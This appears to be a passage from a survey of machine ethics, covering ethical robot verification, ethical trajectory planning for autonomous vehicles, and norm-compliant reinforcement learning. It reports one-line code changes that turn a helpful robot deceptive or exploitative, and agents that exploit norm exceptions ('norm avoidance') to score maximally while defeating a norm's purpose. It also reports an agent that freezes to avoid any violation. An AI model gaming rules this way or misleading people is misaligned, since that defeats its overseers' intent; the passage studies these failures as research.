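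Deciding what to prove is also difficult. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, argue that asking stakeholders for their values is not enough to guarantee that a system is correct, and some dilemmas have no agreed solution. Researchers can still check basic requirements, such as legal limits, and particular scenarios in which the right choice is clear. The e-puck's dilemma suggests that even a modest requirement could be useful. People may disagree about which of two strangers a robot should save, but nearly everyone would accept that it should save at least one if it can. The e-puck failed that requirement in 14 of 33 runs. A model checker could have found the failure if the model had included the robot's half-second updates and two humans in equal danger.

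### If someone changes the scores

A robot that can predict what will help a person can also predict what will harm her. *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2018) demonstrated this with a game in which one NAO knew which of two buttons carried a reward and a second NAO, again playing the human, did not. With the original scoring, the robot pointed out the right button whenever the human headed for the wrong one. Changing one line of the code that scores outcomes made the robot take the reward for itself, and a different one-line change made it mislead the human, although prediction worked the same way in all three versions.

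They consider three ways this could happen outside a laboratory, and propose safeguards for each:

- **A dishonest manufacturer** could build in behaviour that exploits customers. The researchers see no technical remedy, but expect ethical standards and the fear of exposure to discourage it.
- **A user or technician** could choose harmful settings, deliberately or by mistake. They recommend giving robots no adjustable ethics settings at all.
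- **A hacker** could alter the rules, perhaps in a whole fleet of cars. Manufacturers could encrypt the rules, or have the robot confirm them with a secure server and switch off its ethical layer if the check fails. A determined attacker could still steal the keys.

Vanderelst and Winfield conclude that the risks raise serious doubts about putting ethical decision-making into safety-critical robots such as driverless cars, even with strong regulation.

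Their experiment shows that a small change is enough, but not that an ethical layer makes a robot more dangerous than it would be without one. Even a driverless car without a separate ethical layer has to predict where pedestrians will walk so that it can avoid them, and an attacker could misuse those predictions too. The researchers reply that such a car would be much harder to turn into a weapon, because an explicitly ethical robot concentrates control over its behaviour in a few rules. That is plausible, but they did not compare the two kinds of robot.

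Keeping the ethical rules in one place is also the main reason for having a separate layer. Inspectors can examine a few rules there, and a model checker can verify them, which is much harder if the ethical choices are spread throughout the robot's software. Verification alone does not protect against tampering, because a proof about the original program no longer applies once somebody changes a line.

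The proposed safeguards also have drawbacks. A robot that switches off its ethical layer after a failed check would run without that protection whenever the server was unavailable, unless it also stopped work. Fixed rules would stop a malicious user from changing them, but they would also have prevented the care home from adding an exception for the patient whose tablet made her dizzy.

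## Can ethical values be built into a vehicle's controller?

The e-puck's consequence engine chose among about 30 actions. A car's controller has to choose from a continuous range of steering angles and braking forces, and many engineers use model predictive control for this. The controller predicts how the car would move over the next few seconds under different sequences of commands and finds the sequence with the best predicted result. It carries out only the first command, measures where the car and the other road users now are, and plans again.

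Suppose a car plans the next two seconds as ten commands, each lasting a fifth of a second. It carries out the first, discards the other nine and plans again. If a cyclist swerves, the car accounts for it in the next plan, within a fifth of a second.

The designer has to define "best". Gerdes and Thornton (2016), in *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, start with a car that should follow a path while steering smoothly. Its controller looks for the commands that make this cost as small as possible:

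J = C₁ Σ e(i)² + C₂ Σ |δ(j+1) − δ(j)|

Here e(i) is the predicted distance from the path at step i, and δ is the steering angle. A larger C₂ makes the car steer more gently and stray further from the path, and a larger C₁ does the reverse.

### A constraint or a cost

A designer can add an ethical value to this calculation as a constraint, which rules out certain plans, or as another cost. Suppose the car is about to overtake a cyclist. The constraint "stay at least 1.5 metres away" rules out any plan that passes closer, however much time it would save. If closeness is only a cost, the car will pass closer than 1.5 metres whenever that saves enough time.

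Gerdes and Thornton, engineers at Stanford University, match a controller's constraints to deontological ethics, which judges actions by duties and rules, and its costs to consequentialism, which judges actions by their results. They argue that a car needs both, and prefer constraints for avoiding collisions. One reason is that if a designer weights hitting a pedestrian a million times as heavily as turning the wheel, the calculation can become unstable and produce extreme commands. They also worry about incentives. In an example from the researcher Noah Goodall, a car that must hit one of two motorcyclists might choose the one with a helmet because he is more likely to survive, which would discourage people from wearing helmets.

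Sometimes no plan satisfies every constraint, so engineers use soft constraints. The controller satisfies these when it can and otherwise incurs a high penalty that grows with the size of the violation. Gerdes and Thornton propose using these penalties to rank collisions, with the highest for hitting pedestrians and cyclists, followed by other vehicles and then other objects. The car only has to recognise what is in front of it and doesn't need to predict injuries.

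Soft constraints can violate the ranking, depending on the sizes of the penalties and intrusions. Suppose the controller assigns a penalty of 1,000 points per metre of intrusion into a pedestrian's safety zone and 100 per metre for another car's. Intruding 10 centimetres into the pedestrian's zone adds 100 points, while intruding 1.5 metres into the car's adds 150. The controller therefore intrudes on the pedestrian, although the ranking puts her first. A much higher penalty for pedestrians would prevent this but could make the calculation unstable again. As with the NAO robots' safety scores, a strict ranking would be safer, with the controller considering cars only when plans are equally good for pedestrians.

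### A blocked lane and a hidden pedestrian

Gerdes and Thornton treat traffic laws differently from collisions. Drivers routinely cross a double yellow line to get round a double-parked car, so they suggest that the controller assign a penalty to breaking such laws. They simulated a car whose lane was blocked by an obstacle on a two-lane road with a shoulder. With hard constraints on the lane boundaries, the car stopped and stayed there, adding to the obstruction. With a low penalty for crossing the centre line, as in a passing zone, it overtook on the left. When the oncoming lane was too hazardous, it could use the shoulder.

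*Autonomous vehicle motion planning with ethical considerations* (Thornton, 2018) reports experiments with an automated vehicle on an obstructed road with a double yellow line. The experiments showed how such design choices change the behaviour of a real steering controller.

A second controller handled speed at a pedestrian crossing. *Value Sensitive Design for Autonomous Vehicle Motion Planning* (Thornton, Lewis and colleagues, 2018) describes a version in which something blocks the car's view of the crossing, so the car cannot be sure whether anyone is about to step out. The controller keeps estimating how likely that is and adjusts the car's acceleration accordingly. The researchers calculated the best response to each estimate in advance and tested the controller in real time on a closed course. Such a test can provide level 3 evidence, but it cannot show how safe people feel when the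 car approaches them on an ordinary street.

Gerdes has since taken a stricter view of traffic law. In a 2023 interview with Stanford HAI, *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars*, he argues that a car should break the traffic code only when necessary to avoid a collision. A car could therefore cross a double yellow line to avoid hitting a cyclist, but on a strict reading it could not cross the line to get round a parked van, because it could stop instead.

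Gerdes also rejects weighing one person's likely injuries against another's. If a driver runs a red light, he argues, the car should do everything it can to avoid that driver without drawing anyone else into the conflict. This rule limits the plans available to the car and needs no forecast of injuries, which Gerdes considers practically impossible to calculate in time. Taken literally, however, it would forbid the car to scrape a law-abiding driver's door to save the life of a cyclist who had made a mistake.

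### How to share out risk

*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) takes the approach that Gerdes rejects. Its planner, developed at the Technical University of Munich, estimates the risk that each possible path would create for each road user, then looks for a fair distribution of that risk.

Risk here means the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would cause. A neural network predicts where other road users will go and how uncertain that is, which gives the probability. Harm depends largely on how abruptly a collision would change a person's speed:

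Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2v_A v_B cos α)

A and B are the colliding parties, m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle between their directions. If a 1,500-kilogram car hits a cyclist who weighs 100 kilograms with her bicycle, at a relative speed of 10 metres per second, her speed changes by about 9.4 metres per second and the car's by about 0.6. A second formula converts each change in speed into a number between 0 and 1, based on how often such collisions cause serious injury in US crash data. This formula has separate versions for people inside vehicles and people without that protection.

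The planner generates many possible paths and first sets aside any that exceed a maximum acceptable risk. It might reject overtaking a cyclist, for example, if it can stay behind her. Among the remaining paths, it chooses the one with the lowest total cost for risk, comfort and travel time. If every path exceeds the limit, it ignores comfort and time and compares only risk. The risk cost combines four principles:

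J_risk = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − w_B J_R

- **Overall risk (J_B)** is the average risk across all road users.
- **Equality (J_E)** is the average difference in risk between pairs of road users.
- **Priority for the worst-off (J_M)** is the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely, raised to a power γ of at least 1.
- **Responsibility (J_R)** reduces the importance of risks to people who created the danger, for example by breaking traffic rules.

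The weights w scale each principle's contribution to the cost, but equal weights don't give equal influence, because most risks are close to zero while a possible harm can be close to 1. The choice of γ also affects how much influence harm has. If γ is 1, a possible harm of 0.5 adds 0.5 to the cost, while an average risk of 0.02 adds only 0.02. If γ is 4, the same harm adds about 0.06.

According to a later summary by other researchers, Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) objected in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms* that the planner takes some principles out of context and that its principles can conflict. A hypothetical choice between two paths illustrates such a conflict. Both paths stay below the risk limit and have the same worst possible harm, nobody is at fault, and the weights for overall risk and equality are both 1.

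| | Cyclist's risk | Passenger's risk | Average (J_B) | Difference (J_E) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path 1 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Path 2 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.04 |

The planner chooses path 2, which endangers the passenger without making the cyclist any safer. Philosophers describe this problem in the levelling-down objection to equality. With two road users, it arises whenever the equality weight is more than half the weight on overall risk. A designer could avoid it by ruling out any path that is worse for someone and better for nobody.

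The responsibility term has a different fault. Geisslinger and colleagues want the planner never to increase a responsible person's risk without any benefit, but their formula divides the overall-risk term by the number of road users and does not divide the responsibility term. If there are two road users and a pedestrian is 60% responsible, his risk R adds 0.5R through the first term and subtracts 0.6R through the second. On those two terms alone, the planner scores better by endangering him. Dividing both terms would fix this, and the released software may already do so.

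### What 2,000 simulations found

The researchers compared their ethical planner with two others in 2,000 simulated scenarios, some recorded from real traffic and some designed to be dangerous. The other two were a "selfish" planner, which minimised only the automated car's own risk, and a "standard" planner, which did not consider risk. The ethical planner used equal weights. They left out the responsibility principle because the simulated road users did not react to the car, so the tests could not have revealed the fault in that term.

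Most risks were close to zero, so the researchers looked at the 100 highest values for each group. Planning with risk in mind lowered them for every group compared with the standard planner. The ethical and selfish planners differed mainly in how they treated people outside the car:

- **The automated car** faced similar risks under both, with a small shift of risk towards it under the ethical planner.
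- **Other road users as a whole** faced clearly lower risks under the ethical planner.
- **Pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users** benefited most, but still faced higher risks because a collision would hurt them more.

These figures come from the same risk estimates that the ethical planner tries to reduce, so some improvement was expected. The simulated accidents are a more independent test, and their results were weaker, with similar total harm to other road users under the ethical and selfish planners. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute the difference between the estimates and the accident results partly to inaccuracies in the risk model and partly to the small number of accidents. Both explanations are plausible, but the evidence for the main benefit still comes from estimated risk.

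### Risk from the other driver's seat

Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) object in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* that the Munich planner estimates everybody's risk from the automated car's point of view. If the car overtakes through another driver's blind spot and cuts in ahead of her, it may predict no collision because it has tracked her closely. But she has not seen it coming and may feel in danger.

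The model predictive controller calculates each risk twice, once from the car's perspective and once from the other road user's. An "egoistic" setting minimises the first, an "altruistic" setting minimises the second, and a "collective" setting minimises the average of the two. All three also penalise straying from the intended path and speed.

The researchers simulated 683 scenarios of merging, T-junctions and motorway driving. Compared with the egoistic setting, the collective one reduced the risk cost for each other road user by 8.4% to 22.3%, depending on how uncertain they were about the car's movements. The car's own risk cost rose by 7.5% to 8.7%. The altruistic setting produced the highest overall risk because it exposed the car to much more danger without consistently protecting others better. T-junctions made up 547 of the scenarios, so the totals mostly reflect that situation.

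In one merging scenario, the collective car accelerated into a narrow gap when other drivers could predict its movements well, and slowed down and joined behind them when they could not. This seems considerate, although the researchers set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand. They also assumed that, on average, other drivers expect the car to do what it is planning. The model can therefore represent a driver who is unsure what the car will do, but not one who is confident and wrong, as a driver with the car in her blind spot may be.

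*A Framework for Human-Reason-Aligned Trajectory Evaluation in Automated Vehicles* (2025) proposes keeping the existing planner and scoring its planned path by how well it fits the reasons of the people it affects. Its example is a car behind a slow cyclist on a road with double yellow lines. The passenger may want to overtake, the cyclist may want more space, and the law forbids crossing the lines. Such a score could reveal that a planner always favours the passenger, but someone still has to decide how much each person's reasons count.

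### A filter called a conscience

Designers can also leave the original controller alone and correct its output. *Mechanical Conscience* describes a filter that can follow any controller, including one in a vehicle. It changes a proposed action u_base to the action u that minimises:

(u − u_base)² + η Ψ(u)

The first term is the squared size of the change. Ψ measures how far the action violates the norms and is zero if it violates none. The weight η determines how much a violation matters compared with changing the action.

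Suppose the controller proposes an action of 2 and the limit is 1, so that Ψ is the amount by which u exceeds 1. With η = 1, the objective is 0 + 1 = 1 if the action stays at 2 and 1 + 0 = 1 if it is reduced to 1. The minimum is at 1.5, where the objective is 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75, so the filter outputs an action that still exceeds the limit. The corrected action is 2 − η/2 for η up to 2, and 1 for any larger η.

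The paper describes the filter as changing an action only as much as needed to make it acceptable, but if η is too small, the action stays unacceptable. In this example the filter can reduce an action by at most η/2. With η = 2, a proposal of 2 comes down to the limit of 1, but a proposal of 10 comes down only to 9 and would need η = 18. The worst proposals are therefore the most likely to stay above the limit. A designer who knows the largest possible proposal can choose η to cover it, or can make the limit a hard constraint.

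The paper proves that Ψ is zero exactly when the action satisfies every norm, and that a best correction exists under mild conditions. It also proves that raising the weight on violations in the longer-term planning objective never increases the expected total violation. None of these results guarantees that the corrected action is acceptable.

The formula for mechanical guilt, the framework's running total, is:

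G_T = Σ γᵗ D_t

D_t is the violation at time t, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a violation of size 1 adds 1 to the total at the start but only about 0.12 after 20 steps. An auditor would probably want later violations to count more than early ones, or at least equally, which γ = 1 provides. The total never falls, so later good behaviour cannot reduce it. Unlike the guilt variable that Arkin designed for armed robots, the total does not restrict what the machine may do next.

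The reported tests are illustrative simulations. In the largest, four agents crossed a shared space to reach their own goals, over 200 episodes:

| Filter | Time steps with a near-collision | Tasks completed | Guilt compared with no filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.7% | 96.4% | 100% |
| Norms for each agent alone | 17.9% | 95.8% | 92% |
| Norms for pairs added | 3.1% | 92.2% | 18% |
| Norms for the whole group added | 2.4% | 91.5% | 13% |

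The paper usefully shows that judging each agent separately barely helped, because the near-collisions came from how the agents' paths crossed. The same could happen with cars that each drive acceptably by themselves. But keeping a minimum distance is an easy norm to measure, and the paper states that it has not shown the filter to be competitive with existing safety methods.

### Who sets the weights?

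Gerdes and Thornton suggest that the weights could reflect a vehicle's role. A taxi might give more weight to its passengers' comfort, and an ambulance might keep a wider distance from pedestrians. Manufacturers might also use the weights to distinguish their products, although this would affect pedestrians, who have no say in the choice. According to The Wall Street Journal's *How Will Self Driving Cars Learn to Make Life and Death Choices* (2024), the driving-technology company Mobileye can adjust its software so that a sports car drives more aggressively than a minivan.

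Geisslinger and colleagues do not fix the weights or the maximum acceptable risk. They want all road users to agree on them, but also call user choice an important requirement. These aims conflict because, as they point out, passengers have an incentive to ride in cars that protect them at all costs. An owner who could lower the weight on other people's risk could make the ethical planner behave much like the selfish one. It would be safer to let owners adjust comfort and leave the distribution of risk to a public authority. Designers face a similar choice with the reward weights of learning agents.

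*Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) points out that human drivers make ethical trade-offs case by case, while automated vehicles must encode them across all vehicles. A bad choice can therefore affect many more people than one driver's habits do. If a million cars each pass ten cyclists a day, one badly chosen number affects ten million encounters.

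Combining the costs also assumes that different harms can share one scale. Geisslinger and colleagues exclude property damage, age and gender from the harm estimate, and they decline to rank death against a lifelong disability. But in ordinary driving their planner adds the cost of risk to the costs of comfort and travel time, which creates an implicit exchange rate between a passenger's minutes and a cyclist's chance of serious injury. The maximum acceptable risk restricts this trade-off but still allows it below that level.

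Supporters reply that every planner already makes such trades. IEAI's *Autonomous driving new algorithm distributes risk fairly*, from the Munich institute for AI ethics, notes that ordinary decisions about braking and distance implicitly determine who bears more risk. This is correct, since a planner without a term for cyclists still passes them at some distance, and leaving out the term doesn't make that distance fair. Gerdes makes a similar point about dilemmas, where a car will do something whether or not anyone designed its response. But the argument only supports measuring and disclosing how a planner distributes risk. It doesn't show that a weighted sum is the right way to distribute it, and Gerdes rejects that solution.

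None of these researchers reports that a manufacturer has used such a planner on public roads. According to TUM (2023), the Munich team had tested its software only in simulation and planned to try it in traffic with a research vehicle called EDGAR. The closest link to a manufacturer is Gerdes's work with Ford, which by 2023 was using it to develop requirements for automated vehicles. Those requirements concern duties such as keeping a safe following distance, rather than a formula for distributing risk. Manufacturers may use similar methods without publishing them, in which case outsiders cannot check the weights.

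## Can an agent learn to respect norms from feedback?

Engineers choose the weights in a vehicle's planner, and the car calculates its behaviour from them. In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns its behaviour by trial and error instead. After each action, it observes the result and receives a number, the reward. Over many attempts it learns to estimate Q(s, a), the total reward it can expect if it takes action a in situation s and then acts as well as it can. The reward alone shapes the resulting policy, which is the agent's choice of action for every situation.

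### Punish, rank or block

Suppose a delivery robot can take a compliant route worth 8 points or a short cut worth 10 that breaks one norm. If it learns from these points alone, it will take the short cut. Researchers have three main ways to change that:

- **Punish.** The designer subtracts a penalty p for each violation. The short cut is then worth 10 − p, so the robot changes its route only if p is greater than 2.
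- **Rank.** The robot keeps separate estimates of reward and violations, and compares violations first. It takes the compliant route even if the short cut is worth a million points.
- **Block.** A separate program, called a shield, removes the short cut from the robot's options when it reaches the junction.

The penalty needed to change the robot's choice depends on how likely the short cut is to break the norm. If it breaks the norm one time in ten, the average penalty is p/10, so p has to exceed 20. Ranking and shielding avoid this problem. Punishing and ranking are training loops, while shielding is an enforcement loop, so a shielded robot still prefers the short cut.

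### How large a penalty is enough?

*Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning* (Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues, 2022) proposes calculating the weight instead of guessing it. The method first turns a moral value into an ethical reward, which covers both obeying norms and doing what is praiseworthy, and then combines this with the task reward, a step called ethical embedding. In the paper's example, a game about civility, an agent on its way to work finds rubbish blocking its path. It can either throw the rubbish aside, which may hit somebody, or lose time carrying it to a bin.

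A sufficient weight is a penalty per violation that exceeds the extra reward per violation on every alternative. If the delivery robot had a third route, worth 20 points with three violations, a penalty of 3 would reduce the short cut to 7 points but leave the third route worth 11, so the robot would take it. The extra reward per violation is (10 − 8)/1 = 2 for the short cut and (20 − 8)/3 = 4 for the third route, so any penalty above 4 is enough. A finite world has a finite number of policies to compare, so one of these ratios is the largest and some weight exceeds it.

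The method relies on a theorem from the same group's earlier work, restated in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022). According to the theorem, if at least one ethical policy exists, there is a weight at which every policy with the highest combined score is "ethical-optimal", meaning that it does the task as well as any ethical policy can.

The theorem assumes that ethical behaviour is possible, which Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues state as a premise of all their results. It also assumes that the ethical reward describes the value correctly, since it only concerns how to combine that reward with the task reward. The usual way of calculating the weight requires a full model of how the world responds to each action. The agent also has to find the best policy, which a learning agent may not do.

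Neufeld relaxes the first assumption by calling a policy ethical if no other policy has a lower expected total of violations. In a finite world, at least one policy always meets this definition, but it may still break norms. The total also discounts later violations, as mechanical guilt does. With a discount of 10% per step, two violations ten steps from now add only about 0.7 to the total, while one violation now adds 1, so an "ethical" policy would commit two violations later to avoid one now.

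The required weight can depend on a rare situation. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) applies the calculation to a simulated world with a bridge from which people can fall into the water. The minimum weight rose to 3.56 when it had to work in every state, because in one state the agent had almost reached its goal and had to turn back to rescue drowning people. A designer who tuned the weight on ordinary trips could easily set it too low for that state. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to several moral values at once.

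### A supervisor that derives violations

The calculation assumes somebody has already decided which actions count as violations. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (2024), a systematic review, recommends that researchers treat rewards and constraints as established techniques and concentrate on how to represent ethics in them. Neufeld, Bartocci, Ciabattoni and Governatori had begun this work in 2021 with a "normative supervisor", a separate program that uses written norms to determine whether an action is acceptable.

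The supervisor translates the current situation and the norms into a defeasible logic with obligations. A theorem prover then checks whether it follows that the proposed action is prohibited. Neufeld demonstrates this with the arcade game Pac-Man, in which Pac-Man eats pellets while ghosts chase him. A special pellet frightens the ghosts, and he can then eat them for extra points. The norms require Pac-Man to be benevolent. They also state that eating a person is not benevolent, that eating a blue ghost counts as eating a person, and that moving onto a frightened ghost's square counts as eating it. The prover can therefore derive that Pac-Man must not move north when a frightened blue ghost is on the next square north, although no norm mentions moving north.

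The result can serve either kind of loop. In the 2021 version, the supervisor blocks actions that break norms and, if every action does, permits those that break the least. In the 2022 version, it can also send the agent a penalty during training. Neufeld tested the combinations on a grid of five squares by three with one ghost, training each agent for 9,000 games and testing it on 1,000:

| Agent trained on | Supervisor blocks actions in the test | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
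|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game score | no | 68.5% | 441.7 | 0.851 |
| Game score and norms | no | 82.0% | 433.7 | 0.142 |
| Game score | yes | 46.6% | 25.2 | 0 |
| Game score and norms | yes | 86.3% | 448.2 | 0.001 |

Blocking alone prevented every violation but ruined the agent's play, because the agent had learned a strategy that included eating the ghost and then could not carry it out. Neufeld compares this to a car that has to turn back because it learns that a road is private only when it gets there. With training alone, the agent learned a better strategy but still ate 142 ghosts in 1,000 games. Combining the two worked best, with a single violation that occurred when Pac-Man ran into the ghost just as he ate the special pellet.

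Neufeld also proves that the size of the penalty does not affect which policies have the fewest violations, because a penalty of 100 instead of 1 multiplies every policy's total by 100. An agent that ranks violations first can therefore use any penalty, but for an agent that adds up points, the size matters unless the weight changes to compensate. In the delivery example, with a penalty of 1 and a weight of 1, the short cut is still worth 9 points and the compliant route 8.

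Ranking norm compliance above the task failed in a larger maze with two ghosts, where the agents had to rely on approximate estimates. The agent with this ranking stayed in its starting position, where it could not break a norm, and never played. If any risk of a violation outweighs the whole task, the logical choice is to do nothing. A medicine robot with the same ranking might never leave its charging station.

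Neufeld also tested a change of norms in the larger maze by adding a permission to eat blue ghosts but not orange ones. The supervisor applied this permission to an agent trained only on the score, which ate about 0.83 blue ghosts per game and no orange ones. The agent that learned from penalties kept avoiding both, because its inputs included the number of nearby ghosts but not their colour. It learned the difference only after Neufeld gave it a separate input for each colour.

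Contrary-to-duty obligations are also hard to express as penalties. If a robot must stay silent after a refusal but be polite if it does speak, Neufeld's system assigns the same penalty to a polite reminder and a rude one, so the robot has no incentive to be polite. Neufeld suggests grading penalties by how much of the norm system an action violates.

### Advisers that argue about exceptions

The supervisor works from a single set of norms, but the people a robot affects may disagree about when a norm applies. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Luxembourg, builds the disagreement into training. His system, π-NoCCHIO, combines Neufeld's approach with two others:

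- **Jiminy**, named after Pinocchio's cricket, is an adviser that represents each stakeholder by an "avatar", a model of that stakeholder's rules and arguments. It decides which actions are acceptable before the agent acts.
- **AJAR** trains an agent with several judges, one for each moral value. One way for a judge to score an action is to divide the number of surviving arguments in its favour by the number of all surviving arguments for and against it. Nine trivial arguments in favour and one serious objection would then give 0.9 out of 1.

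π-NoCCHIO judges results during training, as AJAR does, but its avatars argue about whether a norm applies. In one example, a self-driving taxi has stopped on a city road, which the norms prohibit. The taxi company's avatar argues for an exception because the vehicle is a taxi. The avatar for law enforcement replies that there is a parking place nearby. The system accepts an argument if nothing attacks it, or if accepted arguments defeat everything that does. Nothing attacks the parking argument, so the company's exception fails, the norm applies and the agent receives −1 for a violation.

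The agent puts avoiding violations ahead of earning reward. Alcaraz rejects a simple penalty because, if rewards have no upper limit, some reward may be large enough to justify a violation. In his example, a taxi can earn 100 points by stopping at once for a customer or 80 points by driving to the parking place at 70 kilometres an hour, but each option breaks a norm. The options that break no norm are driving there at 50 kilometres an hour, which earns 60 points, and at 30, which earns 40 points, so the taxi drives at 50.

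He proposes a tolerance margin to make the ranking less strict. With a margin of 0.3, an agent may choose an action worth 15 points with 0.2 expected violations instead of a fully compliant action worth 10. This could get a frozen Pac-Man moving. But the margin applies to each decision separately, so ten decisions could add up to three expected violations.

The avatars are needed only in training, and removing them afterwards keeps the stakeholders' reasoning private. Investigators could reconnect them after an accident. But without the avatars, nothing checks the taxi's actions while it drives, and a new argument from either side has no effect until somebody retrains the taxi.

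Alcaraz tested the system on a grid of ten squares by ten, where a taxi collects a passenger and drives to a building. It must not drive on the pavement, speed or stop on the road. It can pick up the passenger at a parking place instead, for five points less. He trained agents for two million steps in four versions:

| Version | Difference | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A | Every step costs points | Scored 77, against a maximum of 79 without violations |
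| B | Steps are free until the taxi has a passenger | Scored the maximum of 140.5 without violations |
| C | A simulated operator sometimes cancels the exception to the speed limit | Obeyed the operator |
| D | A short cut crosses one pavement square | The strict agent avoided it, and an agent with a margin of 1 took it |

He assessed each trained agent by watching it in a separate run. Both stakeholders, a taxi company and a police force, were models written for the experiment. The results show that the parts work together, but not that a real company and police force would accept the outcome of such an argument.

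### Switching a norm off

The agent got its perfect score in version B by exploiting an exception to the speed limit. The limit doesn't apply to a taxi carrying a passenger in the evening, because the taxi counts as running late. Waiting carried no penalty until the taxi had a passenger, so the agent waited for evening, collected the passenger and drove fast. It broke no norm and earned the most points possible.

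Alcaraz uses the term "norm avoidance" for cases where an agent uses an exception in a way that defeats the norm's purpose, typically by bringing about the exception itself. People do this too. Dog adoptions rose during the COVID-19 lockdowns, partly because owners were allowed outside to walk their dogs. Similarly, a robot that must not offer medicine a fourth time unless the patient asks for it could learn to say, "Would you like to ask me for your tablet?"

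Alcaraz's definition of avoidance applies when an exception has switched a norm off and the agent then does what the norm would have prohibited. He allows two excuses. One is that something outside the agent caused the exception and the agent had no compliant way to reach its goal. The other is that the agent caused the exception while following a fully compliant path to another goal, which it could not have reached compliantly without causing the exception. As worded, the definition counts behaviour as avoidance if *either* excuse is missing. Driving on the pavement because the road is blocked and there is no other route would then count as avoidance, although Alcaraz regards it as correct. He must mean that *both* excuses have to be missing.

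The agent also needs a test of responsibility. It is responsible for an exception if another available action would have made the exception less likely. The test doesn't depend on motives, which suits a machine with no stated motives. A tram that waited for a passenger in a wheelchair would count as responsible for running late, but the only consequence is that it shouldn't speed afterwards.

Alcaraz proposes three remedies, each a longer ranking. All three put violations first, followed by breaches of norms that the agent itself switched off:

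- **Lex** then goes straight to reward.
- **Lex-C** considers goals reached and then all remaining breaches, even excused ones, before reward.
- **Lex-O** uses the same order as Lex-C but forgives an agent that switched a norm off on a compliant path to another goal.

To test them, he asked three yes-or-no questions. Did the agent cause the exception? Is there a compliant way to reach the goal? Does a second goal require causing the exception? Two of the eight combinations of answers make no sense, which leaves six cases. He compared the remedies with an agent that only maximises reward:

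| Case | Correct behaviour, according to Alcaraz | Reward only | Lex | Lex-C | Lex-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A car's road is blocked and there is no other route | Use the pavement | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| A car's road is blocked but there is a longer route | Take the longer route | no | no | yes | yes |
| A household can use too little shared energy to gain the right to buy more | Use the normal amount | no | yes | yes | yes |
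| The same, but it uses less because it shares with neighbours | Share, then buy | no | no | no | yes |
| A tram can leave late to gain the right to speed | Leave on time | no | yes | yes | yes |
| A tram can wait at a busy stop to serve more people | Wait, but keep to the speed limit | no | yes | yes | yes |

Lex-O's perfect result mainly shows that Lex-O implements the definition, since the three questions come from the same ideas. The test also covers only small diagrams in which every action's outcome is certain. Alcaraz does not report testing the remedies on the taxi that waited for evening, which would have been the obvious next step.

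The fourth case is debatable, and he suggests Lex-C for anyone who disagrees with his answer. Lex-O forgives an agent for causing an exception if doing so also serves a listed goal, however small the benefit. A household could give its neighbours a token amount of energy and then buy as much as it liked. The ranking does not compare the size of the gift with the size of the purchase, so it cannot distinguish this from real generosity.

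Norm avoidance matters for the other loops too. A learning agent could exploit any "unless" clause in a SLEEC rule to avoid the norm, and an enforcer would still record full conformance.

### The price of compliance

Following a norm usually lowers an agent's performance, and designers may want to know by how much before they adopt one. *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making* (Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein, 2021) describes a system designed to calculate this loss. The system plans with a known model of the task instead of learning by trial and error. It keeps the task separate from a moral principle and looks for the best policy that satisfies the principle. The paper defines the "price of morality" as the difference in task value between this policy and the best unrestricted one. For the delivery robot with its original two routes, the difference is 10 − 8 = 2 points, or 20%.

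In theory, following norms can't raise the best score an agent can achieve, but learning agents sometimes score higher with norms than without them. In the small Pac-Man game, the agent with both training and supervision scored 448.2, compared with 441.7 for the agent with no norms, presumably because the agent with no norms had not learned the best way to play. In the larger maze, the agent with both training and supervision scored about 22% less than the agent with no norms, but part of that difference may also come from how well each agent learned.

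A small loss in performance from following a norm isn't always a good sign. The taxi avoided most of the loss from the speed limit by waiting for evening, and a designer who looked only at the size of the loss would conclude that the norm was easy to follow.

### Ethical on average

Averages can also hide violations. If one agent kills one creature in each of ten games and another kills ten in one game and none in the other nine, both average one per game. *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley, 2026) argues that good conduct in one game does not make up for harm in another, so training should judge each game separately.

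They used Craftax, a survival game in which killing harmless animals is an easy way to get food. Their method gives the agent a budget of k violations per game. With v violations and a task reward of R, a game is worth

u = g(v) R − c v

where c is a charge for each violation, and g(v) is close to 1 while v is within the budget and close to 0 once v exceeds it. With a budget of one, a second killing therefore wipes out almost all the credit for the game. The researchers compared this with a penalty that adjusts automatically to keep the average low and with a fixed penalty, choosing agents with similar average rewards:

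| Training method | Average reward | Games with more than one killing | Average killings in the worst tenth of games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget for each game | 34.2 | 0.4% | 1.04 |
| Adjusting penalty | 34.3 | 1.3% | 1.14 |
| Fixed penalty | 35.3 | 13.8% | 2.20 |

The budget clearly limits the worst games, but this comparison used a weak fixed penalty of one point per killing, when a killing was worth about 2.5 points to the agent. A penalty of ten points reduced the share of games with any killing to about 1%, with an average reward of 31.8. A strict version of the new method reduced it to almost zero, with an average reward of 30.9. For a simple ban, a large enough ordinary penalty therefore did nearly as well.

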